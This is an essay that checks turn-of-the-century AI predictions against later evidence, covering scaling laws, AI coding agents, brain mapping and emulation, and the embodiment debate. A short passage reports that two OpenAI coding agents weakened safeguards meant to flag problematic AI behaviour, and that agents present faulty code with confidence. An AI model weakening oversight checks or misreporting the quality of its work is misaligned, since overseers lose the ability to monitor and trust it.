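Deep learning is a self-organising method in Kurzweil's sense, because nearly all of a network's complexity comes from training. It also avoids the weakness Lanier complained about. A misspelled command stops an ordinary program, but a misspelled word in a question to a language model only slightly shifts the numbers passing through the network, and the answer usually stays the same. Lanier had written that software demands perfection "in a universe that prefers statistics," and a network that learns probabilities from examples is statistical throughout. He was right about the flaw in software but didn't expect this remedy. Deep learning bears out Kurzweil's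 claim that learning can add complexity without that kind of brittleness.

Lanier's rule about layers has failed. A network's parameters are a fast layer because every training step changes them, yet they can also change enormously. The same network produces gibberish when training begins and can write working programs when it ends, while the chips and operating system underneath stay the same.

Lanier was right not to count on evolution to write code, but wrong to treat it as the only alternative to a programmer. His comparison with germs helps explain the mistake. Evolution makes random changes and keeps what survives, which is slow when there are many things to change. Training calculates, for every parameter at once, which direction will reduce the error. The digital organisms that Ray and others had evolved by 2000 never held more than several thousand bits of genetic information, and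 Ray admitted that nobody knew how much further evolution inside computers could go. Training has since worked on systems many millions of times larger.

Learning also changes what extra hardware can do. On a faster computer, a hand-written program does the same things, only faster, but developers can use the extra speed to train a larger neural network on more text, which can produce a better network. Scaling laws describe how much networks improve with size and training data.

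The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

- *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, measured as −ln *p*.
- *N* is the number of parameters.
- *D* is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words).
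- *E* is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly.
- *A* and *α* describe the extra error that comes from having too small a network. *A* sets its size and *α* sets how quickly it shrinks as the network grows.
- *B* and *β* do the same for the extra error that comes from having too little text.

Hoffmann and colleagues put *α* at 0.34. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore multiplies the middle term of the error by 10 to the power −0.34, or about 0.46, and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

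Some of the 2022 numbers were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered part of the original data, 240 usable training runs, from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The published formula did not fit those runs. One reason was that rounding *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the last term about 13% too large for a typical amount of text. The original team also confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. The same fault made their reported margins of error too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow margins would have required about 600,000 training runs.

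The corrected values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. They imply that developers use computing power most efficiently when they train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, while the faulty values implied about 70. Hoffmann's team had also used a ratio of 20 for its own large model, Chinchilla, based on two other methods.

The general form of the law has held up better than the first set of numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three ways of counting the parameters in the original models and found that the choice made no meaningful difference to the fit. Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposed a new version and tested it on several collections of training runs. In one, its error in predicting the results of larger networks was about a third of the older formula's,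 but the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions.

### The price of each improvement

The corrected formula shows how much computation progress requires. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. The best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a network ten times larger also needs ten times as much text, and therefore a hundred times as much computation. The middle row of this table has Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters.

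| Parameters | Tokens of text | Computation (first row = 1) | Error that scale can remove | Total error *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1 | 0.356 | 2.173 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 10,000 | 0.069 | 1.886 |

Ten thousand times the computation removes four-fifths of the removable error but lowers the total by only 13%. Put another way, the probability that the network typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 11% to about 15%. (Most of the models behind the formula were smaller than any in the table, so these rows are extrapolations.)

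Each gain is smaller than the last, so the formula gives even less improvement than Vinge's imaginary "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the gains stay the same size. The formula also fits Lanier's warning that problems grow along with processors, because doubling the size of a network roughly quadruples the work of training it.

Yet small reductions in average error can accompany large gains in ability. Most words in a text are easy to guess from grammar and the last few sentences. Only a few depend on following an argument or doing a calculation, so a network that learns to do those things improves its average only slightly. The formula gives the error but not the accompanying abilities, which is partly why people who knew it could still be surprised by what the next model could do.

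Ray's claim about organisation was half right. The organisation of written software did not keep pace with Moore's law, and by Kurzweil's own estimate it fell far behind. But training turns computing power into organisation, though inefficiently, so the lack of a Moore's law for programming did not keep machines unintelligent. Chislenko's claim was correct as he stated it, because he said that anything beyond fast insects would need better design methods, and it did. His insects would stay the same as hardware improved only if their programs were fixed and could not learn.

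Lanier's way out would have been slow if AI developers had relied on Moore's law alone. If computing power doubles every two years, a hundredfold increase takes about thirteen years, and getting from the first row of the table to the last would have taken a quarter of a century. Developers got there sooner by buying many more chips and by finding methods that got more out of each chip, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

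The balance between parameters and text is one example. If the model in the middle row were four times larger and trained on a quarter of the text, it would use the same computation, but its error would rise to 1.992 according to the corrected formula. A developer who knew the right ratio could reach that error with a little over half the computation and no new hardware.

Other advances were less simple. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Earlier language networks mostly read a passage one word at a time, but a transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, so developers can divide the work among thousands of chips. Around the same time, researchers found that a network trained only to predict text also picks up many other abilities, which few people had expected in 2000.

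It is debatable how "unforeseen" all this was. Researchers in the 1980s already had neural networks and trained them by working backwards from the error, and Kurzweil named them in his reply. Someone who thinks that old ideas plus enormous computers explain most of the progress will give Lanier little credit. But nobody in 2000 could have built a modern language model by running the existing methods on faster machines, so his claim that Moore's law would not be enough was correct. He still deserves only modest credit, because the claim could have failed only if no new idea had been necessary, and almost any success involves some idea that nobody had twenty-five years earlier.

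### Software that AI writes

The part of Lanier's argument about "virtuoso engineers" has held up worst. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the company had built what it called an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were contributing code faster and running more experiments. They still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

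The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided, twice the share in March. The share rose more steeply for four-to-eight-hour tasks, from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the agents.

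The agents are also expensive. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's usage in October came to $2,400 a day, 62% more than in September, and usage at the 90th percentile came to $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay these prices itself, but they suggest how much computation the work takes. The researchers seem to think the agents are worth keeping. In a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them, EconoTimes reported.

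Even the example of Linux has come partly true. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes agents that searched the Linux kernel for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take complete control of it. In one run, the agents confirmed 948 flaws and generated a patch for each, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Linux runs most of the machines on which companies train AI models. So neural networks running on Linux are now rewriting parts of Linux, though at people's request rather than after a moment of insight.

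On a strict reading, Lanier's prediction is still open, because it runs until 2050 and concerns engineers that are superintelligent as well as semi-autonomous. But semi-autonomous software engineers already exist. His prediction also assumed that the next half-century of software would resemble the last, and that stopped being true about halfway through.

Lanier also argued that any machine that appeared intelligent did so because people had made themselves stupider to suit it. He pointed to Americans who borrowed money they did not need because a crude credit-rating program would reward them for it. He said there was no real difference between artificial intelligence and the acceptance of badly designed software. This claim has failed as a general account of AI. People may well lower their standards for a chatbot, but whether a patch closes a security hole does not depend on what anyone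 thinks of the system that wrote it, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line.

### What is left of the complaint

The 948 flaws are also evidence for Lanier, who wrote that getting computers to do complex things reliably, "without crashes or security breaches, is essentially impossible", and that engineers could only approximate it at great expense. Linux is among the most closely examined programs in the world, yet after thirty-five years of work by thousands of programmers it still contained nearly a thousand ways for an ordinary user to take over the machine. Kurzweil's landing systems show that careful teams can come close to full reliability in a narrow field. For large general-purpose software, Lanier's claim is still open, with a good deal of evidence in its favour, though agents are reducing the expense.

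Lanier was right about biology too. In 2000, he saw biotechnology companies and laboratories building useful tools in isolation from one another, and predicted "decades of expensive software trouble". More than 25 years later, OpenAI wrote that many widely used scientific tools began as code that a small academic team produced to accompany a paper, with little time for testing or long-term support, so researchers depend on slow, fragile programs that need constant maintenance. OpenAI has a reason to stress the problem because it sells a remedy, but its account still supports Lanier's prediction.

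The remedy works in some cases. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes how agents rewrote BamSurgeon, a program that inserts artificial mutations into DNA data so that scientists can test whether their methods detect them. The new version, HelixForge, runs on graphics processors, the kind of chip used to train neural networks. It processed ten million DNA letters in 27 seconds instead of 1,610 and was also more accurate. The agents fixed a problem of the same kind as Lanier's, whose laptop had become slower at its job because its software could not take advantage of better hardware.

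Lanier's forecast of a planet of helpdesks has failed. He gave it twenty or thirty years, meaning 2020 or 2030, and most people still do something other than look after computers. He may have been partly joking. He also assumed that only people could do the maintenance, which is no longer true.

AI-written software is unreliable in its own way. According to The Decoder, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty code with full confidence. An ordinary program tends to stop when it hits an unexpected condition, so somebody notices, but an agent's mistake may produce code that runs and gives the wrong answer, which a person or another program then has to detect. EconoTimes noted that in October 2026 OpenAI also reported that two of its coding agents had, without causing a crash, weakened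 safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

The agents were about three times as likely to succeed at monitoring training runs for problems as at writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI's summary figures do not explain the difference. Code for running models may be harder to write because it has to fit into a large existing system that cannot be allowed to fail. Lanier might have expected this result, since he thought the difficulty of software was concentrated in such systems.

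His argument from brittleness is half right. Old code did accumulate, and it is still full of faults. But machines learned to prove theorems and write programs, because those abilities come from training rather than from code that people wrote.

His remark that humans had shown no sign of being able to write software that starts a runaway was accurate in 2000, but it is not yet clear whether it will hold up as a forecast. AI agents now do part of the work of building their successors. However, OpenAI expects bottlenecks elsewhere in the research to keep overall progress slower than the growth in code and experiments, and people still decide which systems to scale up.

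## Did the brain have to be understood or copied first?

Kurzweil's main plan for intelligent software was to copy the methods of the human brain. While computers caught up with the brain's raw speed, scanners would record the brain in ever finer detail, until researchers could work out what each region computed. The extreme version of the plan was to copy one person's entire brain.

*The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a symposium transcript, describes a software model of about fifteen regions of the human auditory system, which Kurzweil considered a promising early success. Lloyd Watts had built it from the work of dozens of neurobiologists. In listening tests its results were very similar to people's, and it could pick out one voice by where it came from. Kurzweil called it "a conservative scenario" that researchers would have a detailed model of the human brain within twenty-five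 years, or by 2027. In Computerwoche's interview *Ray Kurzweil*, he similarly predicted accurate simulations of all the brain's regions by the late 2020s.

In the discussion transcribed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil answered that this would hardly matter. Being wrong by a factor of a thousand would add nine years to his forecast, a factor of a million would add seventeen, and a factor of a billion would add twenty-six.

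Those figures assume that computing power doubles about every ten and a half months. If it doubles every two years, a billionfold error causes a delay of sixty years. The answer also covers only the hardware. If the brain is more intricate than expected, someone has to measure and understand the extra detail, and faster chips alone can't do that.

### The chemical organ and the living whole

Ray thought the plan would fail however fast computers became. Neurons communicate mostly by releasing chemicals. Some of these cross a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Others, such as hormones and nitric oxide gas, spread through the blood or surrounding tissue and affect many neurons at once. So the blood that keeps the brain alive also carries messages, and the membrane that holds a neuron together also conducts its signals. Ray concluded that nobody could copy the brain's information processing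 separately from its life support.

He considered two ways of making a copy. One was to build a brain's exact structure out of electronic parts. No known technique could do this, and Ray argued that a metal sculpture of a brain would not work like a brain anyway, because metal has different physical and chemical properties. The other was to find out what each part of the brain does and invent an electronic process that does the same job. That would require a deep understanding of the brain, yet Kurzweil had presented copying as a way to avoid needing one. (Kurzweil had also written that a copier would need to know which mechanisms mattered, and Ray pointed out the inconsistency.)

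Ray's argument about metal does not rule out simulating a brain in software, since chemists simulate reactions on silicon chips that do not need to share the chemicals' properties. Ray noticed that Kurzweil might be proposing such a simulation, but he read the proposal as a plan to build physical neurons. Whether a simulation would work depends on which chemical details the program has to include and whether anyone can measure them. Kurzweil held that it needs only the processes that affect how a neuron handles information. He said in 2000 that experimenters had already made realistic artificial neurons on that basis, leaving out "digestion and so on."

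Denton's objection was broader. In his essay in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, he argued that machines lack properties of living things such as growth, reproduction, self-assembly and mutual dependence between parts. In an embryo, for example, each tissue develops in response to its neighbours. In his reply, *Applying Organic Design Principles to Machines Is Not an Analogy but a Strategy*, Kurzweil accepted much of Denton's description of living things but saw no reason why engineers couldn't use the same principles.

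Kurzweil was right that a machine's parts can depend on one another. The best value for any parameter in a neural network depends on the values of the others, so training has to adjust them together, and nobody designs the pieces separately. If Denton meant that machines cannot have this property, he was wrong. No AI grows from a single cell or heals a wound, as organisms do, but models have proved theorems without those abilities.

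### How much of a brain researchers have mapped

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve an animal's brain after death, cut it into slices a few dozen nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. They then trace every neuron through the stack of images. For decades the only adult animal with a connectome was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons.

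The fruit fly came next. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) mapped 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of one adult female. A larger map in September 2026 covered a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain, who worked on it at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that it took a decade of collaboration. They call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons and describe modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain as "out of reach".

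For mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said scientists should not bother to ask for things like the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came fairly close to producing this. They recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched film clips and other moving images. They then cut the tissue into 27,972 slices. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for twelve days, and five microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. The finished map contains more than 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons, and half a billion synapses.

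Software did most of the tracing, and people have corrected only some of the neurons. For human tissue they have corrected even fewer, as the figures collected by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, show:

| Map | Neurons | Share of the brain | Neurons people have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | all | all |
| Female fruit fly | 139,255 | all | all |
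| Male fruit fly | more than 166,000, with nerve cord | all | all |
| Mouse visual cortex | about 120,000 | 0.2% | a small fraction |
| Human temporal cortex | about 16,000 | 0.00007% | 104 |

Kurzweil can point to the falling cost of mapping neurons, from about $16,500 each for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But at $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. The images would take up more than two billion terabytes.

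The price fell largely because deep neural networks now follow each neuron from slice to slice, a job people once did by hand. Kurzweil expected brain maps to supply the methods for building intelligent machines, but machine learning succeeded first, and neuroscientists are using it to map brains.

### Running the fly

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Researchers have to add that information themselves to get a working model.

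Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

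In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain was an existing model with about 140,000 neurons, wired according to the female fly's connectome. The neurons follow a simple rule known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

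*τ* × d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *I*

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting voltage and *I* is the input from other neurons. The voltage rises with input and leaks back towards its resting value, at a speed set by *τ*. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse to the neurons it connects to, and its voltage resets. The pulse excites or inhibits them depending on the chemical the neuron releases, which the modellers inferred from the microscope images.

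Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed signals between this brain and a virtual body with 87 joints. When a leg touched virtual sugar, the program activated the brain's taste neurons. Virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae, which set off grooming.

The brain controlled the legs only indirectly. In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry commands down from the brain. Eon read a few of them to infer what the fly would do, and left the leg movements to separate controllers that had learned to imitate real flies. Eon's staff set the links between neurons and movements partly by hand. They acknowledged that the simulated vision had little effect on the fly's behavior, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

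About two weeks later, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed that a walking fly proves little. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that any random network connected this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed and acknowledged that his fly was not a full copy. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of Eon's announcement, added that much of the fly neuroscience community had thought a real upload was decades away.

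In September 2026, people online connected the male fly connectome to video games and robots in another round of demonstrations. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

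The chemistry Ray wrote about is much of what these models lack. Brains use hundreds of signalling chemicals that change how neurons respond, but researchers can track only a small fraction of them in a living brain, and most models leave them out. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. Ray's claim that a working copy of a brain would require a deep understanding of it has therefore held up so far, even for flies.

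His stronger claim, that copying is impossible, is still open. The lack of a copied brain is only weak evidence for it, because few people have tried to make one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Kurzweil's prediction of a detailed model of the human brain still has about a year left, but researchers have mapped less than a millionth of a human brain at the level of synapses.

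### A lifetime of computing

The main obstacle to emulation is now a lack of data about real brains, not computing speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single modern chip can reach that speed, although it has too little memory to hold the model.

Estimates of the computing speed needed to match the human brain's performance vary widely. Moravec started from the retina, whose function engineers knew how to reproduce on a computer. He estimated that this took about a billion instructions a second, then multiplied by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's to get about 10¹⁴. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶. He later told Computerwoche that 10¹⁶ would be enough.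 In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed several estimation methods and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough.

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ in that time. At Kurzweil's 1999 figure, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵.

Training a language model takes about six operations per token for each parameter used to process that token. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Its training therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released the same month.

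| Estimate of the brain's speed | Operations in thirty years | Kimi K2's training, in thirty-year lives | Grok 4's training, in thirty-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10¹⁴ a second | 10²³ | 30 | 5,000 |
| Carlsmith, 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 3 | 500 |
| Kurzweil, 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.15 | 25 |

So developers trained these models with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, or much more. This fits Kurzweil's and Moravec's view that machine intelligence would not arrive until hardware had roughly the computing power of the brain.

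But the comparison is loose, partly because nobody knows how much of a brain's activity counts as computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 300,000 and 4 million operations a second. If human neurons take the same number, a whole brain would need between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷, which is more than any figure in the table. The estimates are also of what a computer would need to match a brain, which depends on the program it runs. An operation in training is a multiplication or addition of two numbers, often at low precision, and has no exact equivalent in a neuron.

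A human life also differs from a training run. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and the thirty years don't include that time. The training figures also leave out the failed experiments from which developers learned how to train the final model. Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it. At fifty tokens a second, one copy of Kimi K2 performs about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, roughly a thirtieth of the lowest estimate for a brain.

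### The route and the outcome

Ray thought people confused three kinds of machine: one with as much computing power as a human, one that performs as well as a human, and one that computes the way a human does. He expected machines to reach human computing power someday, doubted that they would then perform as well as humans, and rejected the idea that they would think like people.

He was right to distinguish computing power from performance. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's figure for the brain in 2013, years before any machine could hold a sensible conversation. The performance came later, when developers used large computers to train large networks. The basic unit of those networks descends from a simplified model of a neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, and early image-recognition networks drew on studies of the visual cortex. But developers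 built language models without mapping the brain or translating scans of its regions into software.

Kurzweil's prediction that copying the brain would be the main source of intelligent software has failed, but his prediction that machines would do demanding intellectual work has done much better. Ray's scepticism about brain copying looks sound so far, while his doubt that machines would ever perform at a human level looks much weaker than it did in 2002. Ray guessed that Kurzweil "would probably be content with any route" to intelligent machines.

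### How alien are the machines?

Ray also predicted that digital intelligence would differ from organic intelligence as much as the materials they are made of, even if the two performed equally well. He asked readers to imagine that they were robots who had never seen organic life, and who were given a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water and asked whether it could be made into a computer. The robots might design tiny molecular switches, but they would never think of neurons. Similarly, he argued, people who know only organic minds are badly placed to imagine digital ones. He hoped that digital evolution, running freely on spare computing power, would produce a "fundamentally alien intelligence" that complemented human talents.

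Ray was certain that any AI would be "non-Turing", meaning that its intelligence would not be like a human's. In short conversations, at least, people can no longer reliably tell an AI from a human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had volunteers exchange messages with a person and a model simultaneously for five minutes, then decide which was the person. The volunteers picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time when they didn't. Ray's term refers to this test, although five minutes of imitation is a weak test of whether two minds work alike.

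Brains and artificial networks also show similarities in their internal activity. Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis of natural language processing in everyday conversations*, recorded about 100 hours of conversation from four epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains. They ran the same conversations through Whisper, a speech-recognition network, and used its internal numbers to predict the patients' brain activity. The numbers from its speech-processing stage best predicted activity in brain areas that handle sound and articulation, and those from its language stage best predicted activity in areas that handle meaning. Some match is expected because the brain and the network were processing the same words, and a match does not prove that they use the same steps. Still, the match is greater than one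 would expect from Ray's argument from materials.

The resemblance seems to have limits. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) compared language models with human brain data at many points during training. The match with the brain's language areas improved as the models learned grammar, then levelled off, even though the models kept improving at tasks that need knowledge and reasoning.

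Arithmetic shows a clearer difference. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning to add.

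The models also have different strengths and weaknesses from people. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. Two months later, Alek Safar published ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, on which people scored 89% and the best model 13%. A person who could win a mathematics medal would have no trouble reading a clock. Later models have narrowed that gap, but others remain. For example, OpenAI's agents do some research tasks well and others badly.

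Ray was therefore right to expect different strengths and weaknesses, and that equal performance would not mean identical methods. He was wrong that machines could not pass for human. He had assumed that a digital mind would come either from copying a brain or from evolving freely in its own medium. Developers instead trained networks on human writing, so the models picked up human language and knowledge, and many human habits of expression. The models also needed far more text than a person does. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a thirteen-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. Kimi K2's training text was more than a hundred thousand times as long.

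## Did machines need bodies to become intelligent?

A teenager has heard those 100 million words while also eating, falling over and picking things up. A language model's training involves none of this. Ray had remarked that even a copied brain would need a body, and Dreyfus and Brooks thought that bodies help to make people intelligent in the first place. The embodiment objection, the claim that intelligence needs a body and a life lived in the world, combines three ideas:

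- The attempt to build common sense out of rules and facts will fail.
- A machine needs a body to understand language and make sensible judgements.
- Physical skill is harder for machines than reasoning.

These need separate verdicts, because a machine might talk sensibly without a body and still be unable to fold a shirt.

### Common sense as a skill

By the time Dreyfus reissued his best-known book as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he regarded its main argument as settled history. He had argued against what the philosopher John Haugeland called "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the attempt to produce intelligence by giving a computer facts and rules for applying them.

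Early work on symbolic AI went well. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon showed that a computer's symbols could stand for features of the world as well as numbers. About a decade later Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that obeyed English commands to move simulated blocks. But programs meant to understand children's stories lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Marvin Minsky had hoped that cataloguing ten million facts would be enough to supply it. In 1982 he told a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

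Dreyfus thought common sense was mostly know-how, which nobody can collect as facts. He relied on his brother Stuart's account of how people learn skills such as chess. A beginner follows rules about the value of pieces and control of the centre. A more experienced player notices a weakness on the king's side, and a grandmaster simply sees the right move. Some AI researchers replied that the grandmaster must still be following the beginner's rules unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to saying that people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

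If common sense depends on a person's skills, interests, feelings and bodily abilities, a programmer has to turn all of these into explicit statements. Dreyfus called this task hopeless, though he admitted that nobody had proved it impossible.

The largest attempt was CYC, a database of common sense that Douglas Lenat began in the mid-1980s. Lenat expected that within ten years it would read newspapers and file the new facts without human help. *On the Internet* (Dreyfus, 2009) reports that after fifteen years and at least fifteen million dollars, a demonstration let users search a collection of twenty photographs. A request for "someone relaxing" found three men in beachwear holding surfboards, because programmers had described the picture in terms that CYC could connect with relaxing. A picture of someone doing push-ups would have needed a label saying that the person was making an effort,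 which people can tell by imagining doing push-ups themselves.

Lenat worked on CYC until he died in 2023, and it never became a general intelligence. By then most of the field had long since moved to neural networks. Dreyfus's prediction that the rules-and-facts programme would fail is borne out, and for the reason he gave. (Whether someone could still make it work with enough effort remains open, but few people are trying.)

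The success of deep learning does not count against Dreyfus here. In an essay on the history of the field, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two rival views of the computer, as a system for manipulating mental symbols and as a medium for modelling the brain. The objection to rules applied to the first view. By 1992 Dreyfus was welcoming neural networks as a more plausible approach, because their designers supply examples of situations and responses instead of rules.

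### What Dreyfus got wrong in 1965

Dreyfus had been less careful in his first attack on the field, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation that compared AI research to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues found it strikingly accurate about the AI of its day. Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, because he had repeatedly seen early success lead to grand claims, then unexpected difficulty, then disappointment. He saw that ambiguous language would give computers trouble, that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise things, and that programs worked very differently from people.

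But Dreyfus also wrote in 1965 that "the boundary may be near", that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about non-digital ones. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. All the leading AI systems of 2026 run on digital computers too. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed such achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues gave more weight to his earlier words, which strongly suggested a limit.

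Brooks made a similar complaint in *Flesh and Machines* (2002). He agreed with Dreyfus that how people act in the world depends closely on having a body, but thought Dreyfus was mistaken to say what machines could not do "in principle". By Brooks's account, Dreyfus said that no machine would ever beat him at chess, then lost to an MIT program called MacHack in 1967. Dreyfus next said that no program would beat a nationally ranked player, and later that none would beat the world champion, which Deep Blue did in 1997. Brooks agreed that the computers did not play like people, but thought Dreyfus was wrong to conclude that they would play badly.

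### Chewing gum and whistling

Dreyfus argued that a computer needs a body by asking whether a person can chew gum and whistle at the same time. Someone who has never considered the question can answer it by trying, or by imagining trying. CYC might contain many facts about chewing and whistling and still lack the answer until a person worked it out and typed it in. Such questions are endless, so nobody could store all the answers in advance.

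Dreyfus thought this affected far more than questions about mouths. People live in a world arranged for creatures that have fronts and backs, get tired, and have to walk around obstacles to reach things. He argued that people use this shared background to judge what is relevant in a situation, and that a computer without a body could not do this.

Dreyfus applied the argument to web search in the first edition of *On the Internet*, which he finished in 1999. By Weinberger's (2002) summary, he concluded that attempts to fix search engines with AI were bound to fail because search engines have neither bodies nor interests. *In Defense of Hyperlinks* (Stoner, 2004) quotes his warning that people who moved their minds into computers would no longer be able to retrieve "most of the information we needed".

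Google had already begun to prove Dreyfus's advisers wrong in fearing that the growth of the web would overwhelm search engines. Its method treats a link from one page to another as a vote, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a page that has itself attracted important votes. As the web grew, Google had more votes to count. In the second edition, Dreyfus wrote that the pessimism had turned to optimism and that he had "cut out all the gloomy predictions".

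Dreyfus thought Google had found a way to use human judgement without understanding anything itself. Its computers had no bodies, but they relied on links made by people who did.

A neural network has to extend what it has learned to new cases, and there are always many ways to do that. He also argued, in the 1992 introduction, that a network would do so in ways people find sensible only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs. This argument is a better test of the embodiment objection than CYC, because it applies to the kind of AI that succeeded.

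### Tests of common sense

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test using pairs of nearly identical sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a reader has to know something about putting objects into containers to tell what "it" means. Levesque named the sentences Winograd schemas because Winograd had published a similar pair in the 1970s.

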